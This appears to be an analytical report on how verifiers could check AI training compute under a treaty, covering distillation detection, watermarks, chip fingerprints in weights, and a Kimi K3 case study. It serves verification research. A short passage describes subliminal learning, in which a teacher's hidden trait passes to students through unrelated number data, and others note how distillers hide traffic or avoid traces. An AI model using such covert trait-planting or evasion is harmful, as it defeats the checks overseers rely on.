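Microsoft's phi-4 is a useful check because GPT-4o is known to have written much of its training text. It ranks first on word pairs, ahead of OpenAI's own earlier model, but only joint fifth on rated similarity. DeepSeek-V3 drops from fourth to seventh when the measure changes. Neither column has a threshold above which a verifier could conclude that a model had learned from GPT-4o. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) points out that such methods produce a score or a ranking, but enforcement needs a known rate of false accusations.

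### Testing for a parent model

A model can also resemble another because it is a modified copy. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send a suspect model and its supposed parent the same short random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. They conclude that the suspect comes from the supposed parent only if it agrees with the parent significantly more often than with any control.

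In trials on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct. It detects inherited weights, but a student trained only on a teacher's text inherits none. The test is therefore more useful for checking a state's claim that it fine-tuned a model it had lawfully downloaded.

### Finding the teacher in the student's text

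Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to a model's teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on text from one of five teachers. A classifier based on text similarity did barely better than chance. Sentence structure was more informative. When the researchers looked for recurring sequences of four parts of speech, they identified the right teacher 51 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

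Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, made this idea much more reliable. Their method, SCOUT, builds a profile of each candidate teacher from its typical part-of-speech sequences and drops the ones that all candidates use equally. It then calculates

score = (student's distance from the candidate − other models' average distance from it) / spread of those distances

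A low score means the student is unusually close to that candidate. If the best candidate doesn't beat the next by a set margin, SCOUT names no teacher. Jang and colleagues tested it on 12 public models. DeepSeek had trained the original versions on R1's answers, and various groups had then trained them further. When required to pick the closest candidate, SCOUT picked R1 for all 12, on both mathematics and conversation, so the trace had survived later training, including reinforcement learning.

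A verifier with access to token probabilities can use a different method. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much more probable a candidate teacher's text is to the student than to an earlier version of the student:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

The subtraction is needed because some text is easy for any model to predict. With it, the method picked the right teacher for all 19 students trained for the study and for seven public models that had learned from R1. When given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method got none of the seven right. This seriously limits its use on suspected students of Claude or GPT, whose developers hide or summarize the reasoning.

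Rawat and colleagues also examined R1, which OpenAI suspects of learning from o1. Both o1 and an Alibaba model ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. When the researchers tested for o1's habit of using unusual characters, they found a gap of 0.94, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for students they had trained on o1's text. I suspect something besides o1 contributed to the much larger gap, perhaps the age of the DeepSeek model they used as the earlier version. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study.

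Frontier models can make similar attributions without any special method. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to name the author of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 laboratories. The three best detectors named the correct laboratory for about 98 percent or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 percent of those by the other eight laboratories' models. They attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

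When detectors attribute an open-weight model's text to Claude, the model may have learned from Claude, or the detectors may not have recognised the model and named a familiar one instead. Desai and colleagues think the second explanation accounts for most of these attributions. They make an exception for K3 and GLM-5.3, because the detectors cited specific Claude habits, such as dry wit, that they found far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift between the earlier and newer models.

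### Watermarks and hidden traits

The teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's text. A secret key steers the random choice among plausible next tokens, which leaves a pattern that readers can't see. A student trained on enough of this text faintly reproduces the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model's text with teacher text made under the real key and under decoy keys that the teacher never used in service. For a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to match best, so the chance that it beats 999 decoys and raises a false alarm is one in 1,000.

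The method still detected student models after reinforcement learning, but further training on clean text can weaken the signal. Chang and colleagues report that Claude models released since August 2026 watermark their text, which is too late to cover the May to July exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A watermark also can't show how the student's developer got the text. A model trained on Claude's answers copied from public websites would pick up the same pattern, unless Anthropic used separate keys for suspicious accounts.

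Students can even pick up traits from seemingly unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned on the numbers alone sometimes named the cat as their favorite animal. In principle, a model's owner could plant such a trait as a marker that filtering wouldn't remove. But the effect generally requires a teacher and student built on the same base model, so it wouldn't appear in most students of a foreign competitor's model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Nobody seems to have turned the effect into a test with a known error rate.

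### False alarms

Jang and Rawat and their colleagues measured false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates and counting how often their tests picked one of the others. Chen and Du compared the teacher's students with models trained on ordinary reference answers.

| Test | What the verifier needs | Students detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, mathematics | Text from the suspect and candidates | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
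| Jang and colleagues, conversation | The same | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, familiar teacher | Token probabilities and an earlier version | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues, new teacher | The same | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Chen and Du | The teacher's owner's query logs | All | About 2% |
| Chang and colleagues | The secret watermark key | 45% to 79%, depending on the watermark | 0.1% |

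A "new" teacher is one that Rawat and colleagues left out when they set the threshold for an accusation. A verifier would often have to test for such a teacher. When Jang and colleagues ran the same method, it gave between 3 and 12 false alarms out of 19.

Even zero false alarms in 19 trials is only weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A test with a true rate of 15 percent would produce none in 19 independent trials about one time in 20. So a positive result from SCOUT may be only five or six times as likely for a student as for a model that was not distilled. The students in these trials were also all small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters.

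The trials by Jang and Rawat and their colleagues also leave out the most important innocent explanation. The web contains so much AI-written text that a developer may have trained on a great deal of Claude's writing without ever sending Claude a request. Models also become similar for other reasons. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites post-training as the most consistently identified cause of narrower output.

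If a state publishes its base model, the verifier can partly separate these explanations. Most web text enters during the main run. In the 13 public training histories that Jang and colleagues followed, the teacher's trace appeared when developers fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. A trace that is missing from the base model but present in the finished one therefore points to post-training, though the developer could still have used a public dataset that someone else collected from the teacher.

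The list of candidate teachers can also mislead a verifier. SCOUT identifies the exact teacher much less often when the list includes closely related models. If a state had distilled Kimi K3, and K3 does write like Claude, a verifier whose list omitted K3 might accuse the state of distilling Claude.

A negative result is even less conclusive. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can erase an earlier teacher's trace, and warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use." In Chen and Du's experiment, the evidence was weaker when another model paraphrased the teacher's reasoning, though the test still detected every student at a looser threshold.

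### The teacher's owner's records

Account records avoid the problem of AI-written web text because they show who asked for what and when. Anthropic says it linked accounts to DeepSeek through synchronized traffic, shared payment methods and request metadata that led to specific researchers. It also looked for near-identical prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill, that were sent tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

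Such records can be stronger evidence than any resemblance between models. They are dated, so a verifier can check whether the requests came before the suspect model was finished. But the companies that hold them compete with the accused, and their partners often do too. The records also cover only traffic that the company saw and attributed correctly. Anthropic describes resellers that mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers across more than 20,000 accounts at once, which makes any count of distillation requests uncertain. If a state runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips, no foreign company has a record of it.

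Records also can't prove that anyone trained on the answers. A laboratory might query Claude to compare it with its own model, or to write software. Chen and Du's test could provide the missing evidence, because it uses the logged questions to check whether the suspect model predicts the teacher's answers unusually well. They trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, then measured which group the suspect resembled. A single question gave little evidence, but 500 together separated the groups perfectly. They used a student with 3 billion parameters and assumed that the auditor knew how the suspect had been trained. Repeating the experiment for a frontier model would be expensive, and a neutral auditor would need the company's logs.

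### What a positive result means for hidden compute

Evidence that a model was distilled from a teacher gives the state an innocent explanation for apparent excess compute, but how much it explains depends on how much the teacher improved the model. In the earlier calculation, an apparent tenfold excess raised the probability of a tenfold understatement from 10 to about 28 percent. Suppose the verifier then learns that the model was distilled from Claude, that this improved it as much as a threefold increase in compute would have, and that the reference models had no such help. The unexplained excess shrinks to 3.3-fold, which is about as likely from an honest state as from a tenfold violator, and the probability falls back to about 11 percent. If the distillation added almost nothing, the probability stays near 28 percent.

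Evidence of distillation doesn't rule out hidden compute, because a state can distill a foreign model and hide compute as well. The tests are meant to catch developers who deny having a teacher, but a state accused of hiding compute may want a teacher to be found. Distilling even a little could make it more convincing for the state to claim that its model's capabilities came from distillation. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the right teacher was identifiable after 32 training examples. A large model would probably need more, but a state could easily afford enough of Claude's text to leave a trace.

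None of these methods estimates how much capability a student gained. Lee and colleagues describe their scores as degrees of distillation, but the scores measure resemblance. The strength of the trace can't be used to estimate the gain either. Rawat and colleagues detected all six students of Qwen3-8B, including one that had gained only about 4 points on a mathematics test. They detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, and missed at least one of the two that had gained 6 points or more.

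To measure the gain, a verifier would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's text and compare the results. The verifier would need the base model from the suspect state and the logged exchanges from its foreign competitor.

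## What do published or leaked weights reveal that scores do not?

If a state publishes a model's weights or someone leaks them, a verifier can examine the files as well as the model's answers. The files give the model's exact size, which is N, one of the two quantities needed for the 6 × N × D rule. They may also contain traces of the kind of chip the developer used to create the model.

### Size and number format

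Anyone can work out a published model's total and active parameters from its configuration file, as with DeepSeek-V3. If a leaked copy lacks that file, the shapes of the matrices still give the total. They don't give the active count for a mixture-of-experts model, because the number of experts used per token is a setting rather than a weight. The verifier could run the model with different settings and see which gives the lowest prediction error.

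The files also show the number format, or how many bits store each parameter. At 8 bits each, V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes. The format matters for estimates based on hardware because a chip can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. But a developer can train in one format and publish in another, so the published format only suggests which one was used in training.

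For a large dense model, in which every parameter is active, N gives a practical minimum for the training compute, though not a strict one, since a developer can train a model of any size on any amount of text. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer uses at least 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the compute at least 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². This reaches the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP at about 91 billion parameters. If a state published a good dense model with 405 billion parameters and said it had respected the cap, it would be claiming to have used at most 410 billion tokens, about one per parameter. That would be hard to believe, because a smaller model trained on more text would have done better with the same compute.

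The minimum is less useful for mixture-of-experts models. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like V3, reaches the cap at 4.5 trillion tokens. A developer could plausibly have used fewer or more, so whether the model exceeded the cap depends on D.

Nobody appears to have published a tested method for estimating the number of training tokens (D) from a model's weights or behavior. Scaling laws express prediction error as a function of D and the number of parameters (N), so a verifier who knows N could measure the error on new text and solve for D. But better data also lowers the error, and a verifier using an old scaling law would wrongly attribute much of that improvement to extra tokens.

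The verifier could instead assume that the state used about as many tokens as other developers say they did. Those counts range from about 15 trillion, for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, to the roughly 40 trillion implied by the compute estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. If N is known, this range leaves compute uncertain by less than a factor of three. The range is only a guess, though, because it relies on other developers' claims and the state's token count could fall outside it.

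### Estimating the size of closed models

If a model is available only through an interface, the verifier has to estimate N too. Output speed is one clue, because the chips must read every active parameter from memory to write a token. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so one chip running a model with 37 billion active parameters stored at 8 bits can write at most about 90 tokens a second for one user. With eight chips sharing the work, the limit is about 720, and outsiders can't see how many chips a service uses. Some services also have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once, which raises the speed further.

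According to Li, estimates of a model's parameter count based on its speed or price can be off by a factor of two or more, and estimates based on factual recall tests can be off by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Recall tests also estimate total parameters, not the active parameters that determine training compute.

These errors multiply. If a recall test suggests that a closed model has 600 billion parameters in total, the verifier still doesn't know whether all of them are active or only one in 18, as in V3. The table assumes 15 to 40 trillion training tokens. Its last two rows also assume 33 billion active parameters, as either the true count or an estimate.

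| What the verifier has | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test | 10 billion to 1.9 trillion | 9 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^26 | About 490 |
| Estimate from speed or price, if within a factor of two | 17 to 67 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 | 11 |
| The weights | 33 billion | 3 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 |

With the recall test alone, the verifier couldn't rule out a legal run just below the treaty's cap.

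### How starting values reveal the chip

Many developers don't say which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site and found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40 percent of them. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, the research group of former OpenAI employee Will DePue, published a way to infer the type of chip from the weights alone.

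Before training begins, the developer fills the model with random-looking numbers. An algorithm calculates them from a single starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. PyTorch, a popular software package for training models, splits this calculation among many threads, which run in parallel on the chip. The seed determines a separate list of numbers for each thread.

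Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large job uses 2,048 threads per processor core, so the number of threads depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800, from its Hopper generation, have 132 cores and so use 270,336 threads. Among the newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores and use 303,104 threads, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and use 311,296.

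The threads fill the positions in turn. If there are T threads, and we count everything from zero, position p receives

number ⌊p / T⌋ on the list of thread (p mod T)

where ⌊p / T⌋ is p / T rounded down and p mod T is the remainder. With three threads, thread 0 fills positions 0, 3 and 6. With four, it fills positions 0, 4 and 8, so the second number on its list lands in position 4 instead of position 3. On a Hopper and a Blackwell chip with the same seed, only the first 270,336 positions of a matrix receive the same values. In a matrix with a billion positions, that is less than 0.03 percent.

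Training then changes most of these values, though not all. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints* notes that some weights belong to symbols that never occur in the training text, and these keep their starting values almost exactly. Other weights keep only a faint resemblance to theirs, which a computer can detect by comparing a great many weights. For example, suppose 25 million final weights have a correlation of 0.01 with their starting values. Chance correlations between unrelated sets of n numbers have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.0002 in this case, so a correlation of 0.01 is 50 standard deviations above zero.

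*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that even untrained models favor certain predictions, depending on the random seed used to set their starting values. These biases persist through training, and the paper used them to identify trained models.

DePue's group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout for the ones that best reproduced the surviving traces. It then tested the best combination on weights kept out of the search. With so many attempts, some combination will match fairly well by luck. A draw from a bell curve exceeds 7.3 sigma about once in 6 trillion tries, and the group expected the best match by luck to reach about 8 sigma.

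### Six matches with Blackwell chips

Six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips, which require a US license for export to China. The strongest evidence for each model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test the group reports reached 20 sigma. Older models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

| Company | Older model matching Hopper | Model matching Blackwell | Cores | Estimated number of chips (range) |
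|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash, April 2026 | 148 | 1,000–1,500 (250–4,500) |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Pro, April 2026 | 152 | 2,000–2,500 (750–6,000) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 152 | 2,000–3,000 (1,000–8,000) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | 152 | None given |
| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 | 148 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
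| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 152 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

The newest models the group could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. The group found no trace of Nvidia chips in LongCat-2.0, whose developer, Meituan, says it used other specialized AI chips.

A high sigma value rules out luck but not a flaw in the method, so the group also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The method identified the hardware correctly for all 24, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which it matched to the GB200. This is good but limited support, because a method that was wrong about one model in eight would still get all 24 right about one time in 25.

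Experiments on real chips are more convincing. In the Russian news report *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, Antipov (2026) describes how DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights almost perfectly, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 couldn't reproduce them. For Kimi K3, a GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

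The group identified one other possible explanation, which is that AMD's MI300X chip arranges the numbers in the same way if a developer configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. However, Nvidia's and AMD's chips carry out one of the calculations slightly differently. Owen reports that V4-Flash contained 377 values for which the two results would differ, and that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, but DePue's group still considers AMD very unlikely for these because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way.

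DePue published the code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat part of the work. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of November 16. No detailed technical criticism seems to have appeared since, and neither Nvidia nor the four companies appear to have responded to the study publicly. In December 2025, before most of these models existed, Nvidia did call an earlier report that DeepSeek used smuggled chips "far-fetched".

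### From the chip to the training run

The trace shows which type of chip created the starting weights. A developer could create them on one machine and train on others, so the Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* goes further than the evidence. DePue's group says only that the match supports the inference that the developers also trained on Blackwell chips. That inference is reasonable, since developers have little reason to move a model to another cluster after setting it up, but they might have used a mixture of chips. The method also can't distinguish between chips with the same number of cores, such as the H800 and the H100.

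The weights also don't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who pointed out that Nvidia chips can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said that Moonshot got access to advanced chips in Thailand. So a match with Blackwell doesn't establish that anyone violated export law. That may change. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new US rules will restrict Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

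The estimates of roughly 500 to 3,000 chips per run look like evidence about compute, but the fingerprint contributes only the type of chip. The group used this formula:

number of chips = 6 × N × D / (speed of one chip × 35% × length of the run)

It assumed that most of the runs took two to three months. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. This comparison is a useful check on the assumptions about speed and time, but it relies on DeepSeek's own token count.

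Emergent says the group estimated D, the number of training tokens, "from weight analysis" for companies that hadn't disclosed it. No method for doing that seems to have been tested on models with known token counts, and DePue has little confidence in the estimates. Antipov reported higher estimates from the same study, including 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for V4-Pro, which suggests that the group later revised them.

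In principle, surviving starting values could reveal how long a run lasted. Many training recipes shrink each weight by a tiny fraction at every step, a technique called weight decay. If nothing else changes a weight, then

final value = starting value × (1 − s)^steps

where s is the fraction lost per step. A verifier who knew s and the number of tokens per step could count the steps and work out D. But only the developer normally knows those numbers, and some recipes exempt certain weights from the shrinking. V4-Flash shows the problem, because rows that match their starting values to the last bit haven't shrunk at all. They would look the same after one trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

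### Using the trace to check a declaration

Estimates of training compute from scores are often wrong by a factor of four, and scores reveal almost nothing about which hardware was used. The fingerprint can distinguish a chip with 148 cores from one with 152, and it is most useful for finding undeclared hardware. Suppose a state has declared only Hopper chips and then publishes a model whose fingerprint matches the GB200. The state may have undeclared Blackwell chips, it may have rented some abroad, or it may have started from someone else's model, in which case the fingerprint would come from the original developer's chips. The verifier can test the last possibility by comparing the weights with those of known models, and ask the state about the other two.

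The seed can also help expose a secret training run. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and DePue's group thinks it may be K3 with more post-training. If a state said that a new model was only a fine-tuned version of a declared one, but most of its weights came from a different seed, the state must have done another main run or started from a different model. Finding the same seed would prove less, because a developer can use one seed for several runs. The verifier also has to check most of the model, because a small part can differ from the rest. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from the Hopper period, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300.

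The same analysis would work on a leaked file if enough of the starting values survived. If the file's seed matched one used for the state's published models, the state would find it a little harder to deny that the file was its own. A developer who expects such a test could avoid leaving this trace, so its absence is not evidence about the hardware.

Knowing the type of chip can also affect a compute estimate, because a verifier who checks a declaration against chip-hours has to assume a peak speed for each chip. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If a state declared its chip-hours correctly but said it had used H100s when it had used B200s, it could have done more than twice as much training as the verifier thought possible. A match with Blackwell, the B200's architecture, would show that the verifier's limit was too low, but not whether the state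 had exceeded its declared compute.

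## What explains the capabilities of Kimi K3?

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, just behind the best American models. Within a week, people had attributed its results to its size, better methods, distillation and benchmarks that overstated its abilities, and a White House official had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. Moonshot doesn't appear to have published K3's training compute, so there was no declared figure to dispute. But a verifier would also have had to work out how much each explanation contributed.

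### What Moonshot disclosed

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model, and acknowledged that it still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company didn't give the number of active parameters, only that each token goes to 16 of 896 experts. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applied that fraction to the total and estimated about 50 billion active parameters.

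The technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), came out 11 days after the launch and put the number at 104 billion. The dimensions on Moonshot's model card show why the guess was too low. The 16 experts chosen for each token contain

92 layers × 16 experts × 3 matrices × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 49 billion parameters

and the other 55 billion are in parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers and two shared experts. Anyone who estimated K3's training compute before the report came out would probably have got half the right number.

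Moonshot also reported that K3's "scaling efficiency" was about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, its model from July 2025, meaning that K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times the compute to produce an equally good model. Moonshot attributes the gain to better training data, a larger pool of experts, a form of attention that needs less compute, and connections that let each layer draw directly on much earlier ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) says that in post-training, Moonshot trained nine specialized teacher models of its own and distilled them into one. Neither the report's abstract nor the model card gives the number of training tokens.

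### Six weeks behind, or five months?

K3's distance from the American frontier depends heavily on the test. The table uses scores from Moonshot's launch post, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* (2026), The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (2026), and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), which includes an unofficial estimate of K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

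| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend, web design rated by people | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57.1 | Fable 5: 59.9; GPT-5.6 Sol: 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5% | Fable 5: 53.3%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 44.5% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, unofficial | 155.5 | Fable 5: 160 at the time |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems | About 39% | Close to 90% for some models |

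*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* converts K3's score into a time lag by interpolating between the release dates of the American models that score just above and below it. On the Artificial Analysis index, these are Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, and Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3 with a score of 55.7. K3's score is a third of the way from Opus's to Fable's, which puts it 45 days, or about 1.5 months, behind. On the Epoch index, K3 falls between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, probably near the top of that range.

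The Epoch estimate is rough, since it draws on a small set of benchmarks and has a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published an official score for K3 since. If the estimate is right, though, K3's score was not very surprising. Epoch AI had already found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and Mowshowitz notes that 155.5 is exactly on the Chinese trend line.

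The indexes disagree mainly because they test different things. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. Moonshot's selection of benchmarks also favored K3. Of the 35 it published, 24 tested vision or agentic work, and none was a serious test of advanced mathematics. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort on all of them.

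A verifier's choice of index matters about as much as a threefold difference in training compute. The lags measured on the two indices differ by almost four months. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 Epoch points a year, that is 4.4 points, which corresponds to a threefold difference in compute at Ho and colleagues' average slope.

### How much compute did K3 take?

The 6 × N × D rule gives an estimate once we assume a number of training tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for K2. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. Moonshot is unlikely to have used less text for a much larger model a year later, so the first row below is probably a minimum.

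| Assumed tokens | Reason for the assumption | K3's main run (FLOP) | Compared with K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as K2 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 times |
| 30.5 trillion | Same as K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 times |
| 40 trillion | Slightly more than the 36 trillion used for Alibaba's Qwen3 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.2 times |

My best guess is therefore about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly six times the declared compute of DeepSeek-V3. K3 very likely crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which it would reach at 16 trillion training tokens, but an outsider can't be sure of that from these figures.

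Reinforcement learning used additional compute. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can try out tasks) for training and evaluation. If each sandbox held a single attempt of 50,000 tokens, and each token took 8 FLOP per active parameter, reinforcement learning would have added about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. But the 50,000 figure is only a guess, and a similar guess about R1 was wrong by a factor of more than 100.

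### Scale and method

K3's improvement over K2 gives a rough idea of how much is left to explain. Epoch AI's *Kimi K2* page gives the older model an index score of 141. The rise to 155.5 is equivalent to a 36-fold increase in compute, if Ho and colleagues' slope still holds for models this recent. With 30.5 trillion tokens, the larger training run accounts for a factor of 6.3. The claimed improvement in method accounts for 2.5, which leaves

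36 / (6.3 × 2.5) ≈ 2.3

for reinforcement learning, distillation and anything else. The other two token counts give 4.6 and 1.8. None of these is unusual for honest models, which commonly vary by a factor of about four. The margin of error on K3's index score is also wide enough to cover most of what is left.

This calculation can't rule out hidden compute, because the token count is an assumption, but it does show that K3's scores can be explained without it. Scale seems to be the largest single factor, and the evidence for it is good because anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, K3 roughly matched a model about half its size, which doesn't suggest extraordinary efficiency.

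The 2.5-fold gain from better methods rests only on Moonshot's claim, but it is modest compared with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year. Moonshot has published the designs and much of the code, so outsiders could test them on smaller models, but no one seems to have published such a test of the whole recipe.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to separate the effect of K3's main training run from that of post-training, using math problems that a model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt put the quality of the main run about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or around eight months behind. That suggests post-training closed part of the gap, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot's own reinforcement learning or training on Claude's answers contributed more.

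### The White House allegation

On July 22, six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of acquiring servers with GB300s, from Nvidia's restricted Blackwell line, and of also using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

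Kratsios doesn't appear to have published any evidence with the post. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed instead to K3's technical innovations. ChinaTechNews reported that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, but that argument doesn't address where Moonshot got its chips.

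In November, Unemployment Labs' analysis of the weights matched K3 to a GB200 or GB300. This supports the allegation that Moonshot had access to such chips, but not the claim about Thailand.

Reporting the same month provided evidence that Moonshot depends on chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for Chinese companies' large-scale access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The Business Times reported that the time between Moonshot's releases could double without overseas computing. If chips limit Moonshot's pace, this suggests that roughly half of its computing is abroad. However, the report's sources are anonymous, and Moonshot could have other reasons to warn of delays.

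### Did K3 need restricted chips?

K3's scores are no evidence that Moonshot used Blackwells. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 6,400 H100s could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and its parent company had around 50,000 chips of that generation in early 2025, so a run of this size without Blackwells was plausible for a Chinese developer. Blackwells would have let Moonshot use fewer than half as many chips, or finish sooner and run more experiments. They can explain how the company could carry out such a large run, but treating them as a cause of K3's capabilities in addition to scale would count the same compute twice.

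All the serious evidence about hardware therefore came from the traces in the weights, whatever intelligence Kratsios had, and people who knew Moonshot's plans. Nathan Lambert also wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026) that he had heard Chinese laboratories were getting meaningful amounts of training compute by getting around export controls, but he gave no details about Moonshot.

### How much came from Claude?

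Anthropic's account records are the best evidence that Moonshot used Claude's answers, and K3's prose also shares some features of Claude's. Neither shows how much Claude's answers improved K3.

The dates limit what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A main training run of this size probably takes two to three months, and K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Unless Moonshot had access before the release, Fable's answers must have come too late for most or all of the main run, though they could still have helped with post-training. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for longer, but Kratsios's claim was about Fable.

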